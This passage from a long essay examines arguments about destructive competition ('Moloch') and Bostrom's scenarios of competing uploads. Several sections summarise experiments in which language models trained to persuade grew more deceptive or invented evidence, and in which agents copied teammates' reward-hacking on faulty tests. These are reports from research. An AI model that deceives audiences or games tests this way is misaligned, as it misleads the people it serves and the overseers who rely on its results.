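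The same problem affects premises 4 and 5. Alexander describes how technology could weaken each restraint, but technology could also strengthen some of them. A tracking device that helps an owner catch a runaway slave can also help an inspector catch a polluter. The argument holds only if the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones in the long run, and no general principle guarantees that, so each case needs its own evidence.

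### Training language models to win

Researchers have recently tested part of premise 4, the claim that better persuasion can make it possible to win people over without serving them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, an experiment named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. These were based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 for testing.

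For each item, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each person would think of each version. The trained models then competed against the untrained ones before a simulated audience, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for deception and other faults.

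According to the paper's summary, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

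The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a gain of 7.5 means that the trained model won 57.5 per cent of its comparisons. For sales and elections, the summary pairs a gain from one trained model with increases in bad behaviour from another. The table keeps each model's results together and covers only text feedback, which on average produced the larger gains.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | Fault | Messages with the fault before | After |
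|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
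| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Harmful encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Harmful encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most rose only slightly and stayed low. The big exception was Qwen's social media disinformation, which almost tripled. The faults also weren't closely tied to success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold any better, while Llama's posts won over readers more often and contained less disinformation.

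El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose by nearly a fifth, but election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell slightly. So whether training to win makes models less honest depends on the audience and the kind of dishonesty.

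A test with real people gave the simulation some support. They chose between product descriptions by Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), nearly the same as its 55.9 per cent success rate with simulated customers. But these people judged only the text. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail missing from the original description. A real buyer could discover the mistake, return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, so training on their reactions might produce less deception.

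The experiment resembles the hidden pesticide in Alexander's plantation example more than the bad coffee. The simulated customers could not check anything, so the link between pleasing them and serving them was already weak. The results suggest that a competitor will sometimes exploit such a weakness even when instructed to be truthful, but they don't show how often real markets have one.

El and Zou also encountered a form of coordination. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's system rejected the job because it involved elections. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

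### Whether rivalry is the cause

A model might learn to deceive because it has rivals, or simply because its training rewards persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to persuade without a rival. The models acted as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played a juror, and no one argued for the defence. The prosecutor's reward depended on how much more likely the juror became to convict.

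With a sceptical juror, the prosecutors went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. This kind of dishonesty therefore doesn't require competition, and a monopolist who trained a model only to persuade could get the same result.

Competition may still make the problem harder to fix. When Wei and colleagues also penalized invented evidence and other manipulative tactics, the models used less than half as many of them. Training still made the models more persuasive, but only by about a quarter. Without the penalty, the smaller model's effect on the sceptical juror had risen by about three quarters, and the larger model's had more than doubled. A monopolist could accept a less persuasive model for the sake of honesty, but a company with ruthless competitors might lose its customers if it did, which would put it in a multipolar trap.

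In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts, reviewed how the contest had gone and rewrote their own strategies. After one revision, with deception allowed, the share of contracts won by Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and its bids became more deceptive. But even when the instructions didn't mention deception, agents making a single bid included at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of cases. The client was also an AI, which judged the bids only by what the agents said. The experiment shows that agents can learn to deceive better under competition, but not that competition made them dishonest in the first place.

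For politics, there is better evidence from real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most effective instruction to the models was to concentrate on giving facts and evidence, which changed opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. About two fifths of the effect of a conversation with one of the models, GPT-4o, remained a month later.

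The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made. Training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This supports Alexander's worry that what wins votes can differ from what informs voters. But the models persuaded people with what looked like evidence, not with unlimited charisma, and each person heard from only one side. In an election, opponents and journalists could point out false claims.

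### Cheating by example

Bad behaviour can also spread among AI systems that are not competing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

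Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which the record did not show whether any work had been accepted. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

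This copying works differently from a race to the bottom, although it looks like one. The agents were teammates, and a cheat by one took nothing from the others. No agent was eliminated for being honest, and the models did not change during the experiments. Vaid suggests that agents copied an accepted cheat because it showed them what the group allowed and gave them a method that worked. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

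This difference affects which remedies work. The farmers on Alexander's lake already know that their waste is ruining them, so another warning would change nothing. Among the AI agents, a single message from an honest teammate, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, a warning worked much less well, and 82 per cent of the agents still cheated after receiving one.

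One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. Its agents saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Failing the test had no consequences for them. If the people running the system had kept and copied only the agents that passed, then, like the artists on the rats' island, the honest agents would have disappeared without ever being tempted to cheat.

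## Whether competition must consume every other value

Alexander's first premise is that whenever people can gain an advantage by giving up a shared value, someone will, and everyone else must follow or disappear. Several of his readers grant that this happens in some places but deny that most of life works this way.

### How perfect the competition is

Economists call a market perfectly competitive when it has many well-informed buyers and sellers, every seller offers the same product, firms can enter and leave freely, and goods are not costly to move or trade. A seller who charges more than the others loses every customer. The price therefore falls to the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, and no producer can afford a practice that raises his costs.

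Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), argues that people who despair after reading Alexander picture almost everything as a market of this kind, in which competitors must make any sacrifice that would strengthen them. He replies by listing how Alexander's cases usually turn out. Poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee. Most communities persuade most people to do their share, and many families spend a reasonable amount on housing. The United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on their armies, which is hard to reconcile with an unlimited arms race. Scientists have begun to challenge poor statistics in their own fields. He more or less gives up on Congress.

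Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's own examples one by one, so he has not just picked cases that suit him. But he gives most of them a single sentence and no figures, and some of his answers depend on restraints that Alexander had already named. Food laws, for example, help keep coffee safe. Still, the list is evidence against the view that whenever people can gain a competitive advantage by sacrificing a value, someone quickly does so.

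In his next post, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz argues that perfect competition would destroy everything except what the competitors are competing on. Since much that people value still exists, he concludes that competition must be imperfect. Alexander could accept this and reply that the process hasn't finished.

Readers of that post objected that competitive markets also produce much of what people enjoy. They pointed out that perfect competition removes only "economic profit", which is what an owner earns beyond what he could earn elsewhere. An owner who makes $60,000 a year from his factory, and could make the same running something else, has no economic profit, but he still has an income to spend on things he enjoys, such as a piano.

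Mowshowitz imagined a world where every market is perfectly competitive, including the market for work. Wages there would fall to subsistence, leaving people no money to enjoy the cheap goods. One critic answered that wages fall that far only if the supply of workers is practically unlimited, for instance because people have more children whenever they earn more. For two centuries, people have mostly had fewer children as they earned more. The same critic allowed that cultures with large families might eventually dominate, which returns the dispute to Hanson's argument about population. Employers who could copy digital workers would also have an almost unlimited supply.

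Some competition is already harsher than the perfect competition of textbooks. Mowshowitz calls it "super-perfect" when firms cannot easily leave the market, and his examples are ride-hailing and, at times, the airlines. Firms spend heavily to enter because each hopes for comfortable profits later. Too many enter, and they keep losing money, like the bidders in a dollar auction.

He thinks such conditions tend to destroy themselves. Where nobody can spare anything, people neglect their children's upbringing and let roads and shared rules decay, until a new threat brings the order down. Societies and firms with reserves are more likely to survive. If he is right, this limits how long the worst conditions can last, though the collapse itself would be terrible for the people living through it. This tendency also protects only the kinds of slack that help in an emergency, such as granaries. As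 one reader noted, anything that people can give up for good during a temporary crisis remains at risk, which would include theatres.

Mowshowitz also suspects that many sacrifices bring no competitive advantage. He thinks people mostly give up their slack so that others will see them do it and reward them, though he admits he has not yet justified the claim. If he is right, these sacrifices resemble the bad convention in the country of electric shocks more than the sacrifices on the rats' island, and a group that dropped them would lose nothing.

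### Goodwill, repetition and contracts

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, puts less weight on the structure of markets and more on how people behave. He argues that a little unselfishness makes a large difference. He also points out that people seldom face a prisoner's dilemma only once, because they usually deal with the same neighbours, colleagues and suppliers again and can punish betrayal later.

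Given the prison sentences in Alexander's example, two completely selfish suspects could cooperate even with only a modest chance of meeting again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another one, and that each suspect expects the other to stay silent until betrayed, then confess every time. If both stay silent, each serves one year per round, an expected total of 1/(1 − *d*) years. A suspect who instead confesses every time serves nothing in the first round and five years in every later one, an expected total of 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Silence is better if *d* is above one fifth.

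In theory, the same threat would work for the thousand fish farms. If every farmer switched off his filter for good as soon as anyone else did, a farmer who cheated would earn $999 for one month and nothing afterwards. He would do better to keep filtering as long as the chance of another month was above about 30 per cent. But if each filter had a one in a thousand chance of breaking in any month, at least one would break in 63 per cent of months, and the farmers would soon carry out the threat and ruin the lake. A more forgiving rule would let a few farmers cheat without being punished. Repetition sustains cooperation best in small groups whose members can see what the others do and why.

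Ricón proposes that the lake's farmers sign a contract that binds them only if all of them sign. No farmer can hold out and take advantage of the others, because the contract has no force without his signature. Once everyone has signed, a court fines anyone who switches off his filter.

Ricón anticipates a stubborn farmer who demands a payment *P* from each of the others before he will sign. He would earn 700 + 999*P* dollars a month and the others 700 − *P* each, so together they would still earn $700,000. Ricón leaves such disputes to the courts. But the others earn nothing without a pact, so they could gain from signing at any *P* below $700. At $600, the stubborn farmer would collect $600,100 a month and each of the others would keep $100. Every farmer has the same veto, and if several demand payment for signing, the talks may fail.

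Ricón doesn't mind relying on a court, since the libertarian society he has in mind would have courts. He and Alexander therefore agree that someone must enforce the rules on the lake, but they disagree about how much government that takes. One of his readers gave the real example of the fishermen of Port Lameron Harbour, who treat eleven miles of coast as their own and defend it against outsiders. The reader described this defense as coercion.

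Ricón has better evidence on races to the bottom between governments. If countries had to keep loosening their rules to attract business, he writes, the world would look like a giant Hong Kong. The research he cites found no such race in air pollution or environmental certification, but some sign of one in labour law. One of his corrections helps Alexander's case. Alexander described slavery in the American South as inefficient, but Ricón, following the economic historian Robert Fogel, says it was profitable. If so, the physical limits that are supposed to make cruelty unprofitable protect people less than Alexander thought.

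Goodwill and contracts help most where competitors choose what to give up. For the rats, Ricón suggests private plots whose owners limit how many young they have and so keep some leisure for art. He adds that this works only if the other rats respect property. Rats outside the plots would keep multiplying until they were hungry, and the owners would have to spend some of their leisure guarding their land.

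### When a winner needs several things

Elections reward appearance, as Alexander complained, but the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong notes in *Moloch* that they also reward some substance and punish especially inept leaders. He distinguishes two cases, depending on what a competitor needs to win. If a candidate can win on either appearance or substance, a campaign can drop one and put everything into the other. If he needs a minimum of both, because different groups of voters insist on each, he cannot trade either away completely.

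In a hypothetical 30-day campaign, each day spent on the candidate's image earns two points with one group of voters, and each day spent on policy earns one point with another group.

| What decides the election | Days on image | Days on policy | Days on image if its effect doubles | Days on policy if image's effect doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total of both scores ("or") | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
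| The lower of the two scores ("and") | 10 | 20 | 6 | 24 |

The candidates compete equally hard in both cases, but they spend no time on policy when the total score decides the election and most of their time on it when the lower score decides. In the second case, a better technique for polishing their image leaves them even more time for policy. Alexander expected stronger persuasion to crowd out good government. Whether it does depends partly on whether voters who care about policy can withhold something the candidate needs.

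This protects only what somebody with that kind of power demands. The coffee plantation needs workers and customers, but it doesn't need the rare bird, and one day it may not need the workers. The people making the demand must also be able to tell whether the candidate or the plantation has met it. A candidate who can fake a policy doesn't need to have one, just as the language models in El and Zou's study could please simulated customers with details the customers couldn't check.

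Armstrong expects better information to help here. Journalists and bloggers could easily publicise a pesticide that makes coffee drinkers ill, and technology should make such discoveries easier. He concedes this won't work in every case. It seems least likely to work when the harm is slow or falls on people who never hear of it.

### Values that competition produced

If competition only destroyed values, it would be hard to explain why any exist. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a LessWrong post by a newcomer to the forum, argues that selection acts on individuals and groups at the same time, so both generosity and selfishness persist in a balance that shifts with circumstances. The post illustrates this with an invented history. Selfish individuals do better among the Spartans, so the Spartans become more selfish, until their generals cannot agree on a battle plan and Athens wipes them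 out. The Athenians then spend a thousand years being kind to each other, and the ferocious Macedonians overwhelm them.

On this view, competition produces generosity, so there is no reason to expect competition to eliminate it. Mowshowitz goes further, asserting without proof that imperfect competition, including evolution, creates all value. Another reader of Alexander suggested that the rats might have taken up art because flattering self-portraits attract mates. In that case, a rat that gave up art would have fewer offspring.

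But selection may not preserve a value that it once favored. Human parents who loved their children left more descendants partly because human children are helpless for years. An agent that reproduces by copying itself as an adult has no helpless young, so it would lack this reason to evolve anything like parental love.

The post also argues that people's idea of what is good adapts to the system they live in, so people in a harsher or more hierarchical world might come to like it. That could well be true, and it supports Hanson's expectation that our descendants will be basically happy. But it doesn't answer Alexander, who wants things such as art, philosophy and love to survive and would not be satisfied if people were content without them.

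### The frontier between competitiveness and value

A simple model shows how optimism about the past can be consistent with pessimism about the future. It places the world on a graph, with one axis for how well it fulfils humanity's deepest values and the other for competitiveness, which covers success in war, politics, persuasion and profit. Resources and knowledge set a frontier. Some changes below the frontier improve both values and competitiveness, but once the world reaches it, any gain in one means a loss in the other.

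A smith with iron to spare can make more swords and more shields. Once he has no iron to spare, he can make more swords only by making fewer shields. Similarly, two people negotiating a job begin with changes that suit them both, such as a better starting date, and end by haggling over the salary, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Public education probably moved many countries upwards on both axes, since literate citizens could enjoy books and also made better workers and soldiers. In the model, such opportunities run out when technology stops advancing or slows down enough. The world then reaches the frontier and slides along it towards greater competitiveness at the expense of everything else. If the model is right, Mowshowitz's evidence comes from before the world reaches the frontier, and we can infer little from it about what happens afterwards.

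A reader asked why the world should slide in that direction rather than towards human values. The model's author agreed that nothing in the graph requires it. The direction follows from how he defines competitiveness, as whatever tends to survive and spread. By that definition, the most competitive arrangements do tend to take over, but how much of what people value they contain remains an open question.

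The answer depends on the shape of the frontier between competitiveness and value. If the most competitive point on it has zero value, competition leads to the outcome Alexander fears. If cheerful, curious workers are the most productive, a good deal of value survives. The author assumes that competitiveness and value are mostly independent, because most ways a system can change have nothing to do with human values. Even if they are, the most competitive world is unlikely to be the best one, but it could still contain things people value.

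Discoveries can also move the frontier, which is the limit on how much competitiveness and other value the world can have at once. A smith who learns to make a sword with less iron can make more swords and still have more iron left for other things. As long as such discoveries come faster than competitors can exhaust them, the world never has to give up its remaining values to compete. Nobody has measured competitiveness or those other values, so we don't know how close the frontier is.

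### Alexander's later stories of competition

*The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), a fable Alexander posted a year after *Meditations on Moloch*, tells the history of life much more hopefully. The Goddess of Cancer orders every creature to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows the first single cells a vision of flowers, tigers and dolphins. They long for it but say they were made only to compete. She answers that they need not stop, because multiplication will lead them to her. Cells that join as eyes and nerves can reach new islands, where they multiply far more than those left in the swamp.

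The same thing happens at larger and larger scales. Animals form packs and hives, people form villages, and chieftains find that peace, art and science make their empires richer. The Goddess of Cancer keeps sending tumours, freeloaders and wars, which do great damage but never quite undo the cooperation.

The first step has a real basis in biology. *Organisms as societies* (Oxford University Press, 2018) notes that the cell biologist Rudolf Virchow described the organism as a "cell state" in 1859, and gives growing knowledge of cooperation among microbes as one reason to revive the comparison. Bodies also limit competition among their cells. The cells start with the same genome, which removes most of the reason to compete. Damaged cells can destroy themselves, and immune cells attack tumours. One critic of *Meditations on Moloch* concluded that Alexander's argument proved too much, since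 it implies that early animals would have broken back down into single cells.

The fable ends differently from its earlier episodes. People spread across the stars and live contentedly because the kinder goddess has slowly worn away their drive to conquer. Alexander doesn't say what advantage this gives them over any rival. The goddess's last vision also includes "omnibenevolent angels" who rule everyone and closely resemble the Gardener.

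*Studies On Slack* (2020) makes a related argument. Alexander imagines a planet of blind animals that can evolve eyes only by acquiring three parts in order. All three would be a great advantage, but one or two are useless, and each part forces the animal to eat 1 per cent more food. If the slightest disadvantage is fatal, every animal born with the first part dies without offspring, and eyes never evolve. Where food is plentiful or luck often decides who lives, the descendants of an animal with the first part may survive long enough to acquire the other two. With no competition at all, a few animals might get eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread. Alexander compares the blind animals to water in a puddle that cannot climb a hillock to reach a deep pit beyond.

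No animal can choose to compete less, because the others would replace it. *Studies On Slack* therefore relies on two layers of competition, in which groups that compete with one another set rules for their members. For example, a university can give its researchers tenure so that they can spend years on a project that may fail, and it gains prestige if some of them succeed. In Alexander's other example, Toyota developed better methods behind Japan's high tariffs, and American tariffs were low enough that it could then beat American carmakers in their own country.

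His readers found weak points in this argument. One argued that slack solves the easier problem and leaves the harder one of finding a useful direction. Evolution has hundreds of thousands of directions to try at every step, and animals free from competition would evolve at random. On Earth, partial eyes were useful, so selection kept favouring better ones. Bell Labs, the monopoly laboratory that Alexander praises for inventing the transistor and the laser, also directed its research by choosing staff carefully and sometimes asking even famous scientists to change subject. Another reader noted that tenure spread largely because teachers organised for it in the nineteenth century, often at universities that were already centuries old, so competition among universities cannot have produced it in the way Alexander suggests.

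The same reader checked an experiment that Alexander used to show how badly selection between groups can go. Researchers had favoured beetle groups that stayed small. According to Alexander, the beetles simply became cannibals. Cannibalism did increase in some groups, but others matured more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Selection between groups can produce restraint as well as cannibalism, at least when an experimenter applies it and the beetles in each group are closely related.

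In 2014, Alexander treated coordination mainly as something that people set up against competition. The two later works revise this view by arguing that competition between groups creates coordination, and even slack, within those groups. A competitor that gives up everything for an immediate advantage may therefore lose to one that doesn't. This weakens the first premise, because others need not always follow a competitor that makes this trade.

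Slack doesn't protect the values Alexander worried about most. In his account, it survives because it eventually helps a group win. Toyota's years of protection produced better cars, but a society that spent its slack on poems nobody else wanted would gain nothing over its rivals, and might lose to a society that spent the same slack on research. The account also depends on competition between groups. If all of humanity formed one group, no rival would be left to punish it for treating its members badly.

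### Replies that stop short of the far future

Mowshowitz and Ricón both limit their optimism. Mowshowitz says that the usual ways of resisting destructive competition will not work against an artificial general intelligence or any similarly powerful optimiser. In *Perfect Competition*, he adds that a static, technologically advanced world might no longer suffer the shocks that now bring down societies without reserves, and he calls this a huge problem that needs more attention. Ricón thinks people are mostly safe from multipolar traps until uploads or a hostile superintelligence arrive, and he does not solve either problem.

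Alexander's forecast is about these cases. The critics explain better than he did why coffee is usually safe to drink and why most people have evenings off. But their explanations depend on surprises, neighbours who will meet again, customers who can refuse to buy, and groups that have rivals, and a sufficiently advanced economy might have none of these.

Yet losing such protections would not by itself destroy what people value. Competition selects against humane values only if holding them puts agents at a disadvantage. If humane agents could copy whatever their rivals did, as Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds, they might keep their initial share of the world even through a long and merciless competition.

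## Bostrom's argument about competing digital minds

Bostrom's 2004 essay is about competitors who can copy themselves, buy new mental abilities and discard old ones. Unexpected events, neighbours and demanding customers might do little to restrain them. He considers what would be left of them after enough competition.

### Whether the past is a guide

Bostrom accepts the historical record behind the Panglossian view. Simple, unconscious replicators evolved into creatures with minds, language and reason, and in the past few hundred years technology and culture have brought longer lives and far more wealth. But he denies that this record is a good reason to trust future evolution, including the evolution of ideas and machines.

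Bostrom first objects that this progress may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arose, it died out before anyone there could wonder about its origins. Everyone who did wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long run of success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so they couldn't tell from their past whether such success is rare or common. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the failures.

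The reasoning assumes a universe with enough planets for observers to appear somewhere even when the odds are poor. It also applies only to the steps that had to happen before anyone could ask about their origins. People were already asking in 1700, and no selection effect of this kind guaranteed that their descendants would live longer than they did. To discount that more recent progress, Bostrom needs his second objection, that a trend can end even if it was inevitable while it lasted.

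Bostrom sets aside sudden disasters, such as an asteroid or an engineered plague, and any decline into simpler forms of life. In both of his scenarios, evolution keeps producing more complex and capable things, but what people value disappears anyway.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

In the first scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers gradually learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect them to parts of other minds. These modules may need training before they can work together. Modules that follow a common standard are more useful, so the pressure to standardise grows.

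An upload can then buy services it used to perform for itself. Bostrom imagines one wondering why it should know arithmetic when it can buy time from Arithmetic-Modules Inc. It hires a language module to do its talking, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and manages its affairs better than it could. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer to do their own thinking to people who knit their own cardigans. These uploads are less efficient, so those that outsource replace them over time.

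This result can come about even if no upload wants it. Suppose a mind has twenty functions and earns 2 per cent more for each one it outsources. Outsourcing one function makes little difference, but an upload that outsources all twenty earns about 49 per cent more than one that outsources none. If wages have fallen close to the cost of staying alive, the upload that does everything itself cannot earn enough to survive.

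Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares AIs that win because they don't have to respect human life with "Spiegelman's monsters", which came from a laboratory experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a virus's genetic material in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and kept moving samples to fresh tubes. Strands that had lost most of their genes took over because they were quicker to copy. The researchers were supplying what the virus normally needs those genes to get, much as the module companies supply what an upload would otherwise need a mind for.

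How much digital minds could outsource depends on how closely the parts of a mind must fit together. Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. Outsourcing would then hardly work, and the most efficient unit might be roughly a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to expect this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy a module or send much information directly to another brain.

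Bostrom also mentions the economics of the firm as background. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying every task on the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a price. By the same reasoning, an upload would stop outsourcing when dealing with another supplier cost more than it saved, though nobody knows how much of the upload's mind would be left by then.

Bostrom thinks most of us would give moral weight to the new entities only if they could be conscious. We generally assume that companies and states have no feelings, so we value them only for what they do for people. We also see no harm in deleting computer code, or in removing a diseased part of an epileptic's brain if the rest then works better. A society of entities that aren't conscious could be far more intricate than ours and still contain nobody whose welfare mattered, which is why Bostrom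 calls it "uninhabited". He doesn't mind machines replacing flesh, since a conscious machine would count as an inhabitant.

### All-Work-And-No-Fun

The workers in the second scenario are conscious, but they have nothing to enjoy. They do intense, dull, repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting have disappeared because they no longer help anyone multiply.

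People in the Stone Age danced and told jokes, although they faced much harsher selection than people do now. One explanation is costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Dancing or wit may similarly be reliable evidence of health, intelligence or good allies. If digital minds also had to impress one another, they might stay playful.

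Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he doubts it. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and a mind that reproduces by copying itself needs no mate. A digital mind could also let an auditor inspect it directly, which might prove its qualities with much less effort than a song. Professional lenders already prefer to check a borrower's bank statements rather than judge by designer suits. If future minds do use displays, these might be beautiful, but they might also be ugly, worthless in themselves or harmful. Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

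In *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's later book, readers raised a good objection to the point about auditors. An accounting firm could already certify a man's wealth, fitness and social skills, yet men don't court women with certificates. One answer was that the first man to try it would look odd, which sends a bad signal. Another was that appreciating art shows culture as well as money. Displays might therefore last long after a cheaper method exists, at least among minds that judge one another as people do.

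### An unusual period of history

Bostrom points out that if people mainly wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, men would donate as much sperm as they could and women would become egg donors, but few do. A strong sex drive used to produce enough children by itself, but birth control now lets people have sex without having children, and human nature has not yet adapted. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's inherited desires no longer match what selection favours in their present surroundings.

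If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom expects that selection would close the gap. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants, or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change could have the same effect sooner. He cites research on twins in which university-educated women had 35 per cent lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling, while Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive success than women of other religions.

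Bostrom (2009) later added that human evolution is probably unusually fast now, because people's surroundings have changed so much. The Hutterites, whose women had nine children on average, kept growing even though many members left. But people's surroundings are still changing, and the groups with the most children today may not have the most in a century. The thought experiment of a frozen world shows only that small families and rising incomes are not a condition that evolution will preserve.

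### A population that doubles every day

Uploads would not need pregnancy or childhood, which limit how fast human populations grow, and Bostrom thought a population of uploads could double in days or less.

The table starts with one upload, doubles the number of copies daily, and compares this growth with that of two economies. Today's world economy doubles about every fifteen years, according to Slate Star Codex. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects an economy of uploads to double every few weeks, and the table uses three weeks.

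| Day | Uploads | Economy that doubles in 15 years | Economy that doubles in 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.001 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.003 | 1.94 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1.004 | 2.69 |

By day 33 the uploads would outnumber humans. Average income would soon collapse in either economy. A welfare system that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would quickly go bankrupt. Colonising space would not help for long. Even if settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, their territory would grow only with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow it.

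The uploads could not follow this curve for long, because each needs a computer to run on. Once they had filled the spare machines, their numbers could grow only as fast as factories built more. Copying would still drive wages down in the way Hanson had described, until the uploads were in the Malthusian condition. A few enthusiastic copiers would be enough to cause this, and Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if that helped them multiply.

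In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether private property could protect those who limit their numbers. In his example, two clans start with the same number of members and the same amount of capital, and both double their capital every ten years. One doubles its membership every twenty years and the other every five. After a century, each member of the slower clan is 32 times as rich as at the start. The faster clan would have about a million times as many members, each with about a thousandth of the capital each member started with, if poverty had not stopped its growth long before. If a government pooled the property of both clans and divided it equally, everyone would have about one five-hundredth of the starting amount per person.

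So secure property could keep the cautious clan rich, while continual redistribution would make everyone poor. One reader in *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that this is awkward for anyone who wants to give capital to people without any but dislikes the idea of an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

Copyable workers now exist in another form, as AI systems. On the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace wrote in April 2026 that AI is industrialising cognitive labour, which was slow and expensive to expand when it came almost entirely from human brains. Companies decide how many copies of today's AI systems to run; the systems do not spend earnings on copying themselves. Even so, the price of work these systems can do will tend to fall towards the cost of running one more copy.

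### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for agents that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Their rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The eudaemonic agents might lose all their resources and die out, as animals do when a more efficient species takes over their habitat. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

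For example, suppose that eudaemonic agents own half of all wealth and their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. After a thousand years, the eudaemonic agents are about 21,000 times as rich as at the start, but their share of all wealth has fallen from a half to about one part in 19,000.

Bostrom calls this outcome a disaster, though many people would be quite happy with it. His reason is that the other agents, which he compares to a fire, would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used for something more meaningful. This will most persuade people who think a world is better if it has more good lives in it. Someone who only wants art and friendship to survive somewhere might accept a tiny share of the resources, as long as it was secure. Bostrom doubts that it would be, since a small minority would depend on far stronger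 neighbours to respect its property.

Later in the essay he takes the milder position that the aim is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents have. On this view, other agents could be beneficial even if they reduced the eudaemonic share, provided that they increased that total. Robots that own property but feel nothing might do this. By that standard, the thousand years in the example are a disaster only if the faster group took resources that the slower group would otherwise have used. If the slower group's growth depended on trading with the faster one, both might have gained. But in a race for unowned space, the slower group would lose whatever the faster one claimed.

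Bostrom gives no probability for either scenario. He doesn't need one to argue against the Panglossian view, because describing bad outcomes that nobody can rule out is enough to show that confidence in evolution is unjustified. But such outcomes may still be very unlikely, so the essay gives little guidance on how worried to be.

### What *Superintelligence* added

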